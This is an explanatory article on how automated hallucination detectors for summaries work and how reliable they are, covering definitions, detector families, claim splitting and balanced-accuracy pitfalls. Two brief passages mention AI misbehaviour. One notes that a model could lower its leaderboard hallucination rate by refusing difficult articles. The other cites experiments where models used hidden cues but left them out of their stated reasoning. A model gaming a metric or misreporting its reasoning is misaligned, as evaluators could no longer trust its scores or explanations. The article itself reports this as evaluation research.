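# Reliability of Automated Hallucination Detectors for Summarisation

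## What an automated hallucination detector judges

Language models summarise news articles, medical notes, meeting transcripts and search results. Some of these summaries contain statements that the original document (the source) contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. An automated hallucination detector is a program that looks for hallucinations by comparing a summary with its source, then returns a verdict or a score. A summary is faithful only if the source supports everything in it, so a single hallucination makes it unfaithful.

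A small invented case shows what the comparison involves. The source has two sentences: "Tuesday's ferry from Dover to Calais did not sail because of high winds. The 140 passengers booked on it crossed on Wednesday." Here are three summaries of it:

- High winds stopped Tuesday's Dover ferry, and its 140 passengers crossed a day later.
- High winds stopped Tuesday's Dover ferry, and its 140 passengers crossed on Thursday.
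- High winds stopped Tuesday's ferry from Dover, in Kent, and its 140 passengers crossed on Wednesday.

The summary with "a day later" is faithful because it rewords the source without adding anything. The one with "on Thursday" contradicts the source. The one with "in Kent" adds the county, which is correct but does not appear in the source.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true. Suppose a source reports that 140 people booked a ferry, but the company miscounted and only 104 had. A summary that gives the number as 140 is faithful but false, and one that gives it as 104 is true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 750 summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. Given that passage, "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination, although it is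 correct.

The literature uses "hallucination" for two kinds of failure, which *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) classifies as factuality and faithfulness. Factuality errors include a chatbot's answer that 19 countries use the euro, where the annotation gives 20, while faithfulness errors are responses that depart from a document the user supplied. Checking the euro answer requires facts about the world, which change whenever another country joins, but checking a summary requires only the source, which is fixed. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) place *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, their test of detectors that run on a laptop, under faithfulness because the labels in their data are based on a supplied source.

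### Contradiction and unsupported addition

The Thursday summary and the Kent summary fail in different ways. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that the source lacks. They counted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source as neither. Their intrinsic class includes more than contradictions. For example, one system summarising an article about the London mayoral race wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The name and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that Khan had held the office. Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for content that the passage contradicts.

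An extrinsic hallucination may be true. Another system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of the same article, which does not give the year. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination. They thought such additions were acceptable when they improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. In the output of the summarisers they tested, however, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

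In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) express the distinction in logic, using D for the source, E for knowledge about the world, and s for a sentence of the summary.

- s is Contradicting if D implies that s is false (D ⊨ ¬s).
- s is Fabricated if D implies neither s nor its negation, and D and E together do not imply s either.
- s is Out-Dependent if D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.

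"Crossed on Thursday" is Contradicting and "Dover, in Kent" is Out-Dependent. If the summary had put Dover in Sussex, the addition would have been Fabricated. A detector given only the source cannot tell which county is correct. The definitions apply only where the source does not conflict with real-world facts, so they do not cover the passage about water with a smell.

Annotators applied this scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models. About 12% of the sentences were Fabricated, 9% Out-Dependent and 3% Contradicting. Additions were much more common than contradictions, and many of them were true.

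Rules differ on whether a true addition is a fault, but the definition of faithfulness above treats it as one. So does *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the guide to a commercial detector from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which counts any new information as ungrounded. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, is stricter and requires the source to support each statement "explicitly and unambiguously". Such rules are hard to apply to inferences. AWS sells its check in two tiers, and in the stricter one even a reasonable inference lowers the score, so "a day later" could lower the score of the faithful ferry summary. The other tier allows for reasoning. Human annotators also disagree about borderline cases.

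### Grading the severity

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish an added county from an invented diagnosis. Bao and colleagues used four labels instead. The example of consistent text below comes from the ferry case, and the other examples are slightly reworded from theirs.

| Label | Meaning | Source, then summary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports it | They crossed on Wednesday, not Tuesday → They crossed a day later |
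| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader finds it acceptable or welcome | Tesla's Model S sells for $79k → Tesla makes the Model S |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination; people may classify it differently | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late → The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | I ate the pizza → I threw the pizza away |

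Unwanted hallucinations are either intrinsic, meaning that the passage contradicts them, or extrinsic, meaning that they are neither inferable from the passage nor true. The Kent summary would probably be labelled benign and a Sussex summary unwanted, so these labels, unlike a pure faithfulness check, depend on facts about the world.

The rows run from best to worst, so a disputed case ranks below a clear but harmless one. Annotators label spans (stretches of words), and each summary takes the worst label among its spans. Bao and colleagues score a detector as correct when it flags unwanted and questionable summaries and passes benign and consistent ones. A strict detector that flags the Kent summary is therefore marked wrong on FaithBench, even though it is right by the definition of faithfulness. This matters when interpreting the close-to-chance scores of most detectors on FaithBench.

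The choice of cut-off also affects a summarising model's measured hallucination rate. In FaithBench, a deliberately hard selection, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, rising to 83% when questionable and benign hallucinations are included. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate rises only from 44% to 61%.

### Inputs, outputs and the unit judged

The basic input is a source and its summary. Some products require additional input. AWS's check, for example, also takes the user's question and uses it to compute a separate relevance score. It limits the source to 100,000 characters and the response to 5,000.

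Many detectors return a number, and a threshold turns the number into a verdict. HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model from the company Vectara, returns a value between 0 (hallucination) and 1 (consistency), and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives 0.5 as Vectara's recommended threshold. Other scales run the opposite way. For example, one of Faujdar and Kadvani's detectors computes one minus the probability that the source implies the summary, so a high score marks a likely unfaithful summary. A score's name doesn't always show which way its scale runs. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, call HHEM's output a "hallucination score", although by their definition a low score marks a likely hallucination. In what follows, flagging a summary means judging it unfaithful and passing it means judging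 it faithful, whichever way the scale runs.

Detectors also differ in how much text they judge at a time. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the source text, Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, the police investigate for a month, and Philips may carry on trading. In the summary, Amazon makes record sales, is investigated for a month and is ordered by the police to shut down. The summary contains three errors: it calls the sales a record, names Amazon instead of Philips, and adds a shutdown order.

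A detector that judges the whole summary labels it "unfaithful", as it would a summary with a single error. A detector that marks entities can catch "Amazon" but not "record", which isn't a named entity. One that marks spans can catch both, though annotators may reasonably disagree on whether to mark "record", "record number" or the full phrase. Claim splitting breaks the summary into single statements and checks each one. It would reject the statement that the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, without showing whether the company or the order is wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer to have a language model describe each error in a separate sentence. These descriptions are the most informative output but the hardest to score automatically, because two correct descriptions may share few words.

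A detector can even judge an unfinished sentence. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on text that breaks off partway, and counts a fragment as supported if some sensible completion of it would be.

Verdicts on small units need a rule for combining them. Usually, one bad unit is enough to make the whole summary count as inconsistent. *TRUE* (2022), which converted several older datasets to yes-or-no labels, counts a summary as consistent only if all its sentences are. Rates per sentence and per summary therefore differ greatly. In Ding and colleagues' data, about 15% of sentences are Contradicting or Fabricated, and summaries average five sentences. If the bad sentences were distributed at random, 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, of summaries would contain at least one. The true share is presumably lower, because the bad sentences cluster in the output of the weaker models.

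### Misses and false alarms

A detector errs when it passes an unfaithful summary (a miss), such as the one with "on Thursday", or flags a faithful one (a false alarm), such as the one with "a day later".

Papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead. Their meaning depends on which class a paper labels positive, and there is no agreed convention for this.

| Work | Positive class | A "false positive" is |
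|---|---|---|
| Faujdar and Kadvani | Hallucinated | a false alarm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hallucinated | a false alarm |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | A reported error | a false alarm |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or benign | a miss |
| Harary and colleagues, error analysis | Supported | a miss |

Harary and colleagues use both conventions. Their headline scores treat unfaithful text as the positive class, but a false positive in their error analysis is an unsupported fragment that the detector accepted. A low false-positive rate may therefore mean that a detector seldom flags faithful summaries or that it seldom accepts hallucinations, depending on how the paper defines a positive.

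### What people use detectors for

One use is screening, where the detector's verdict is used to accept or reject a single summary. With AWS's check, the owner of an application sets a threshold, such as 0.7, and the software blocks every response that scores below it. A higher threshold blocks more hallucinations but also more good text. The owner can instead have the check report its result without blocking anything.

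Detectors are also used to rank language models. Vectara runs a public leaderboard for which each model is asked to summarise more than 7,700 articles, under a prompt that forbids inference and outside knowledge. The detector HHEM scores the summaries, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals are excluded, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. For that reason, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

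Detectors also guide the models that write the summaries. In the system by Harary and colleagues, a detector scores the candidates for the next word during writing, and the system penalises those that leave the text with a probability of support below 0.5. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to create training data. The detector marks unsupported statements in a draft, the model revises them, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no more or the system reaches a fixed limit. Training on the pair of draft and revision then teaches the model to prefer the revision.

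Clinicians counted the hallucinations in patient discharge instructions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They found 29 with ordinary prompting, 31 when the model revised its drafts without a detector, 22 when a detector guided the revision, and 15 after training on the pairs. The counts are small, but the comparison with unguided revision suggests that the detector, not revision alone, reduced the hallucinations. Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's errors also enter the training data. A false alarm can lead the model to remove something the source supports, and a missed hallucination stays in the version that the model learns to prefer.

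## How detectors reach a verdict

Early detectors reused models built for other purposes, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Later ones mostly use either models trained on examples of unsupported text or a prompted general language model. Some of the older methods are still used. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), for example, measures faithfulness with SummaC and AlignScore, which date from 2021 and 2023.

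### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and returns three probabilities: that the first implies the second, that the first contradicts the second, and that it does neither. The simplest detector uses the whole source as the first text and the whole summary as the second, but this works badly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although the source did not support the summary's last sentence. They traced the problem to the models' training data, which consist mostly of single sentences.

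Their detector, SummaC, therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. In the same example, four source sentences and three summary sentences give twelve probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
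| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, because one source sentence can be enough to support a summary sentence. It then averages these maxima, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. If eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j, and the summary has n sentences, then

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

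Averaging can hide an unsupported sentence behind supported ones. If a summary's two sentences score 0.95 and 0.15, their mean is 0.55, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that took the minimum instead would score the summary 0.15 and flag it. The problem grows with length. Four sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.15 have a mean of 0.79, which would fall only to 0.76 if the unsupported sentence scored zero. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point, because two sentences that each score 0.55 have the same mean as the pair in the first example.

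The minimum fits the definition of faithfulness better, since one hallucination makes a summary unfaithful. Yet when Laban and colleagues tried it, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of unfaithful summaries flagged and the share of faithful ones passed) fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) suggests that this happens because averaging smooths out noise, whereas a single score that is too low decides the minimum. If an entailment model wrongly scores 5% of supported sentences below the threshold, and these errors are independent, the minimum flags 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of faithful five-sentence summaries. The mean avoids most of these false alarms but misses more unfaithful summaries.

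The threshold of 0.5 in the example is not part of SummaC. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled summaries set aside for the purpose. Someone who applies the detector to new material without such labels has to guess the threshold.

A second version of SummaC scores each summary sentence differently. It sorts the sentence's entailment probabilities into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the resulting histogram into a score. One stray high value therefore affects the score less than it would if the detector took the maximum. This version still averages the scores across the summary's sentences, so high scores for the other sentences can offset a bad sentence's low score.

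Both versions have trouble with summary sentences that combine information from several source sentences. The faithful ferry summary, "High winds stopped Tuesday's Dover ferry, and its 140 passengers crossed a day later", draws on both sentences of its source. Neither alone implies all of it, so SummaC may wrongly flag it as unfaithful. Laban and colleagues also tried comparing each summary sentence with one two-sentence block of the source at a time, but this made little difference to accuracy. The blocks did not overlap, so evidence in the second and third sentences of a source was still split between two blocks.

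### Question answering

Another approach is to generate questions from the summary and answer them from the source. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a summary in which the Knicks beat the Bucks, but in the source they beat the Rockets. The detector selects "the Bucks" from the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" and answers it from the source. The answer, "the Rockets", does not match, so the summary gets a low score.

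Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had introduced a detector of this kind called QAGS. It works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. One model generates about 100 questions to fit these answers. The program removes duplicates and other poor questions and keeps the 20 most probable.
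3. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares, and averages the results.

In one example from a rugby league report, the answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is Kevin Sinfield according to the summary but Joel Moon according to the source. The mismatch shows readers where the error is, which an entailment model's score alone does not.

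Counting shared words is a crude way to compare answers. For example, "a day later" and "on Wednesday" are both right answers to the question of when the ferry passengers crossed, but they share no words. QAFactEval therefore uses a model trained on human ratings of answers. It also takes the selected phrase as the summary's answer, so it has to look for an answer only in the source.

QAFactEval has two rules for unanswerable questions. It drops a question that even the summary does not answer, because the question is probably faulty. If the summary answers the question but the source does not, the question scores zero. Without this penalty, a wrong answer can match by accident. For example, a name may appear in both texts but in different roles, and a model that has to give an answer may return that name. When Fabbri and colleagues removed both rules, balanced accuracy on their development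 data fell from 77.5% to 67.4%.

A faithful summary can still fail because one of the models makes a mistake. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, the source reports that the rock group Twisted Sister will perform two shows, and the summary reads "The band will perform two shows." The answering model wrongly treated "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the question scored zero. When Fabbri and colleagues forced the model to answer, it returned "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80. In another example, a fluent question about a footballer's selection for England led to a mismatch, but a clumsier question that kept more of the summary's words led to the right answer.

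Question-based detectors miss an error when no question tests it. Selecting only names as answers produced about three possible answers per summary, compared with more than ten for noun phrases, and lowered accuracy sharply. Detectors catch an error in a verb only if the error changes an answer or makes a question unanswerable. Averaging dilutes errors here too, since a summary still gets 0.95 if one of 20 questions scores zero and the rest score one.

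*QuestEval* (2021) also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary. It is meant to measure relevance as well as faithfulness, so a faithful summary can lose points for leaving something out. Question-answering detectors are also slow. Laban and colleagues timed two of them, including QuestEval, at 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC on the same graphics card. Researchers have mostly stopped using this approach, though *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) still used QAFactEval, alongside AlignScore, to check text generated from data.

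### Models trained for the task

Training a detector takes many examples of faithful and unfaithful text. In 2021, according to Laban and colleagues, human-labelled datasets typically held no more than about 2,000 summaries, so researchers have mostly manufactured examples. For FactCC (2020), researchers took sentences from news articles and altered them by rule, for instance by adding a negation or swapping a name or number.

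Such edits cover only the errors someone thought to program, and some create no error. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Falsesum, a later system that uses a model to make the edits. In the source article, a "water-logged sinkhole" nearly swallowed a fire engine. Falsesum replaced "sinkhole" with "water" and labelled the result unfaithful, although it is arguably still correct.

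TrueTeacher trains a detector using errors that summarising models make on their own. Gekhman and colleagues trained five summarising models of different sizes and ran them on a large collection of news articles. A much larger language model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. The researchers used the resulting examples, about 1.4 million, with existing entailment data to train a smaller model as the detector. It reads a source and a whole summary together and returns one score.

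The smallest of the five summarisers wrote 40% of the inconsistent summaries. Its mistakes are real, but they may not resemble the subtler ones of current models. Some of the labels are also wrong. Specialists checked 100 of them and found errors in ten of the 50 "consistent" labels but only one of the 50 "inconsistent" labels. About a fifth of the training examples labelled consistent may therefore contain hallucinations, which could teach a detector to miss them. The effect appears limited, because filtering the data to improve the labels did not improve the detector, and the detector scored higher than FLAN-PaLM itself.

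AlignScore, also from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from existing datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrasing. Its developers converted each example into a pair of texts with a label or score for how well they agree. To judge a summary, AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compares each summary sentence with each chunk. It then averages the highest score for each sentence, as SummaC does. The larger chunks make it easier to find evidence spread over neighbouring sentences, but a summary can still get a high average when one of its sentences is unsupported.

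Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that many of the "wrong" answers in these training data were similar or identical to the right ones. AlignScore's developers had used a language model to create them for the question-answering examples. The detector was also unreliable on names and numbers. It gave a score of 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". When "2,000 ft" was changed to "2000 ft" in a claim about the height of some mountains, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. Wang and colleagues trained a new model on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. It gave the misspelled claim 0.44 and the claim without the comma 0.86.

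For MiniCheck, language models wrote much of the training material themselves. One of the two procedures in *MiniCheck* (2024) keeps a statement fixed and varies the source:

1. GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written statement into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences and so supports the statement.
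4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence left out, and checks that the affected fact has lost its support.

For example, the two sentences "The passengers had tickets for Tuesday" and "They crossed on Wednesday" together support the fact that the ferry passengers crossed a day late. Without the first, nothing shows that they were late. The other procedure starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and a program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time to check which facts the remaining text still supports.

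These procedures train a model to combine evidence and detect when a piece is missing. They create unsupported statements by removing evidence rather than contradicting it, so examples of contradiction come mainly from the existing entailment data in the training set. The main version of MiniCheck was trained on only 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. It classifies one sentence at a time, using a threshold of 0.5. *MiniCheck* reports that most detectors of this kind return scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold has little effect. A later seven-billion-parameter version was trained on examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying the Verifiers*).

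Vectara has disclosed much less about HHEM, the detector behind its leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several Vectara employees, describes the training details as confidential. It names only one of the training datasets, RAGTruth, in which people labelled hallucinations in the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which kinds of error the rest of the training data contained.

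The first version of HHEM could read at most 512 tokens, which is too few for many news articles. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announces a later version without this limit and compares the two on a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary names a director and two writers who do not appear in the passage. The first version scored it 0.98, meaning almost certainly consistent, while HHEM 2.1 scored it 0.26. Vectara reports that the newer model processes a 4,096-token source in 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

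### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and an instruction to decide whether the source supports the summary. It needs no special training, so a user can change the standard of faithfulness by rewriting the prompt. The prompt may also include a few labelled examples.

A model judge's verdict depends on the wording of its prompt. One prompt in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) defines intrinsic errors as "misinformation that is present in the original text". Read literally, this describes a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source. Another prompt in the paper asks GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two summaries. The model tended to reject both as uninformative, so the researchers added an instruction to choose the more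 faithful one in that case. A judge may therefore mark a summary down for faults unrelated to hallucination.

Some detectors prompt a model for only a verdict, while others have it write out its reasoning first. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) found that written reasoning improved ChatGPT's judgements considerably, although some of the reasoning was false. Gekhman and colleagues saw no such gain in early tests with FLAN-PaLM. Written reasoning helps a person review a verdict, but it may not be what produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their explanations.

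Software must then convert the reply into a pass or a flag. This is easiest if the prompt dictates a format, such as a final "yes" or "no", or a JSON object (text with named fields that a program can read). *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a judge to classify models' reasoning and instructs it to reply only with a JSON object. If a judge uses more than two labels, someone has to decide how to merge them. Seo and colleagues, for example, count both "contradictory" and "not attributable" as unfaithful. The software also needs a rule for replies that don't follow the format, because passing those summaries risks missing hallucinations and flagging them risks false alarms.

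A plain "yes" or "no" has no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Combining several judges can give a graded result, and it also reduces the influence of any one model's bias, such as a preference for its own writing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark led by Google, tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. It originally used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. The judges first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the user's request, then check whether the document supports everything in the rest. The benchmark's developers tested several prompts on separate data before choosing one. For the updated version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), they selected new judges by testing models and prompts on 320 private examples.

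Judges can also change without warning, because the companies that host them update the models. Vectara tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with a prompt that another team had used on the same data. Its results for precision (the share of flagged summaries that really are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful summaries flagged) were almost the reverse of the other team's. Vectara, which sells a competing detector, suspected that model updates were responsible but did not establish this. Still, a user who relies on a hosted judge should record the exact model version and retest the judge after an update.

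### Claim splitting

Any of these detectors can check a summary claim by claim. A language model splits the summary into statements, the detector checks each one, and a rule combines the results. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, and FActScore, a 2023 method for checking generated biographies, both work this way.

*MiniCheck* gives the example of a transcript in which two people discuss which problems airlines can control. According to the summary, some airlines regard both the weather and labour problems as outside their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four claims:

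- Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
- Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control.
- Experts disagree about the weather.
- Experts disagree about labour problems.

The expert in the transcript accepts the excuse about the weather but not the one about labour. The claim that experts disagree about the weather is therefore unsupported. A detector that checks the sentence as a whole could easily miss this, because the other three claims are supported.

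Checking every claim separately is expensive and can be slow. Biographies of 110 to 150 words in the FActScore data contain 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. In the tests for *MiniCheck*, a sentence typically contained two to four claims. Splitting sentences into claims raised the cost of using GPT-4 on about 13,000 examples from $107 to $212. MiniCheck without splitting cost 24 cents. Vectara found that RAGAS with GPT-4 could take 35 seconds to judge a response against a 4,096-token source.

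Splitting summaries does not reliably improve a detector's accuracy. In *MiniCheck*, splitting left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, helped some of the smaller detectors slightly and made others worse. Tamber and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter model to split summaries, also found mixed effects. The larger version of AlignScore improved clearly, but its smaller version and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model got worse. Using a splitter of that size also removes much of the advantage of a small detector that needs little computing power.

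Errors in splitting a summary into claims can affect the verdict. If the splitter leaves out a claim, the detector never checks it, and a hallucination can pass. If the splitter changes a claim, the detector may flag something the summary does not contain. Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. Suppose a source reports that the winds were high, but that an engine fault stopped the ferry. A summary that gives the winds as the cause is unfaithful, but if the splitter produces only "The ferry did not sail" and "The winds were high", both claims pass.

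Claims can also lose the context that gives them meaning. Seo and colleagues quote the statement "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and discarded about 42% of them, which a language model had classified as either unverifiable or too ambiguous to verify on their own. A rewriting step can replace pronouns and add missing names. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the statements, depending on the dataset, but the rewriting did not improve average accuracy.

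A detector that checks claims separately still has to combine the results into one verdict. *MiniCheck* counts a sentence as supported only if all its claims are. Applied to a whole summary, this rule means that a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, with independent errors, will flag 64% of faithful summaries that contain 20 claims. Scoring a summary by its share of supported claims avoids this, but a summary with one serious hallucination among 20 claims can then still score 0.95.

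### Probabilities and internal states

Some methods use information about how a model produced the summary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If a word depends on the source, removing the source should make that word less likely. For a word w, the difference is

log p(w | source, earlier words) − log p(w | earlier words)

A value near zero means the model would probably have written the word even without the source. This could expose "Kent" in the ferry summary, since "Dover, in" already makes "Kent" likely. But many harmless words, such as "the", also have values near zero, and an error can have a high value if it misuses something from the source, such as by putting a name in the wrong role. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, list two detectors for summaries, Enfa and Harim+, that use probabilities with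 and without the source.

These calculations need word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. A separate model can supply probabilities in place of the one that wrote the summary. BARTScore, which Fabbri and colleagues included in their comparison, measures how probable a summary is according to a summarising model called BART. It works on text from any system, but a low score may only mean that BART would have phrased the summary differently.

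Reading a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output, requires still more access. The user must run the model and record those numbers, which is possible with downloadable models but usually not with commercial ones. SelfCheckGPT, another method in Luo and colleagues' survey, needs only repeated responses to the same prompt. It treats statements that vary between responses as suspect, so a hallucination that the model repeats every time can go undetected.

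## Balanced accuracy and what it leaves out

Researchers usually test a detector on summaries that people have already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Comparing the detector's predictions with these labels sorts the summaries into four groups, which form a table called a confusion matrix. In the version below, the positive class is "unfaithful".

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
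| Unfaithful summary | True positive (TP) | Miss, or false negative (FN) |
| Faithful summary | False alarm, or false positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

All the common measures of accuracy come from these four counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of faithful summaries that it passes.
- Raw accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
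- Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged summaries that really are unfaithful.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and sensitivity.
- Macro-F1 = the average of this F1 and the F1 for the faithful class, which is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

Suppose two detectors, A and B, check the same 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are unfaithful. A has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.90, while B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.30.

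| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Misses | 70 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 630 |
| Faithful summaries passed | 810 | 270 |
| Raw accuracy | 84% | 36% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 25% | 12.5% |
| F1 | 27% | 22% |
| Macro-F1 | 59% | 34% |
| Unfaithful share of passed summaries | 8.0% | 3.6% |

### Why raw accuracy misleads

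A program that passed all 1,000 summaries without reading them would have a raw accuracy of 90%, higher than either detector's, but it would catch no hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

Real test sets can be just as uneven. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced AggreFact, which combines nine sets of labelled news summaries. Part of AggreFact is now in LLM-AggreFact, a larger benchmark that also covers other kinds of text. The CNN/DailyMail test set in LLM-AggreFact has 501 faithful summaries and 57 unfaithful ones, so a detector that passes every summary gets 89.8% raw accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy.

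In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a detector of the same name, which their company sells and which combines answers from three language models. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, GauntletScore and one of the three models used alone each made 49 errors. Both had a raw accuracy of 91.2%, only slightly better than passing every summary. But GauntletScore missed 24 unfaithful summaries and raised 25 false alarms, while the single model missed 36 and raised 13, so their balanced accuracies differed, at 76.5% and 67.1%.

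### Equal scores, opposite errors

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, however many summaries each contains. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes it as the probability that the detector correctly judges a summary picked at random from a randomly chosen class. Random guessing therefore scores 50% on any mix of summaries.

Because balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, the number of faithful and unfaithful summaries determines how many false alarms count as much as one miss. The example has 100 unfaithful summaries and 900 faithful ones, so catching one more unfaithful summary raises sensitivity by one percentage point, and nine more false alarms lower specificity by one point. One miss therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. Detector B catches 60 more unfaithful summaries than detector A but raises 540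 more false alarms, nine for each extra catch, so the two have the same balanced accuracy.

In balanced accuracy, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends only on the share of unfaithful summaries in the test set. If half of the summaries were unfaithful, one miss would count as much as one false alarm. If 2% were, one miss would count as much as 49 false alarms. This weighting need not match the harm that each error does in practice. A hospital may want few misses and a newsroom few false alarms, but a balanced accuracy of 60% doesn't show which error a detector makes more often, so either could buy the wrong one.

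*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) provides real counterparts to detectors A and B. Godbole and Jia tested detectors on sentences from summaries of broadcast interviews, part of the TofuEval dataset. GPT-4-turbo, used as an LLM judge, had a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, and a RoBERTa-based version of MiniCheck had 68.8%. GPT-4-turbo missed 59.3% of unfaithful sentences and raised false alarms on 3.7% of faithful ones, while MiniCheck missed 37.3% and raised false alarms on 25.1%. About a fifth of the sentences were unfaithful, so among 1,000 sentences GPT-4-turbo would miss about 119 unfaithful ones and raise 30 false alarms, while MiniCheck would miss about 75 and raise 201. The paper's tables list the miss rate as the false-positive rate because they treat "supported" as the positive class.

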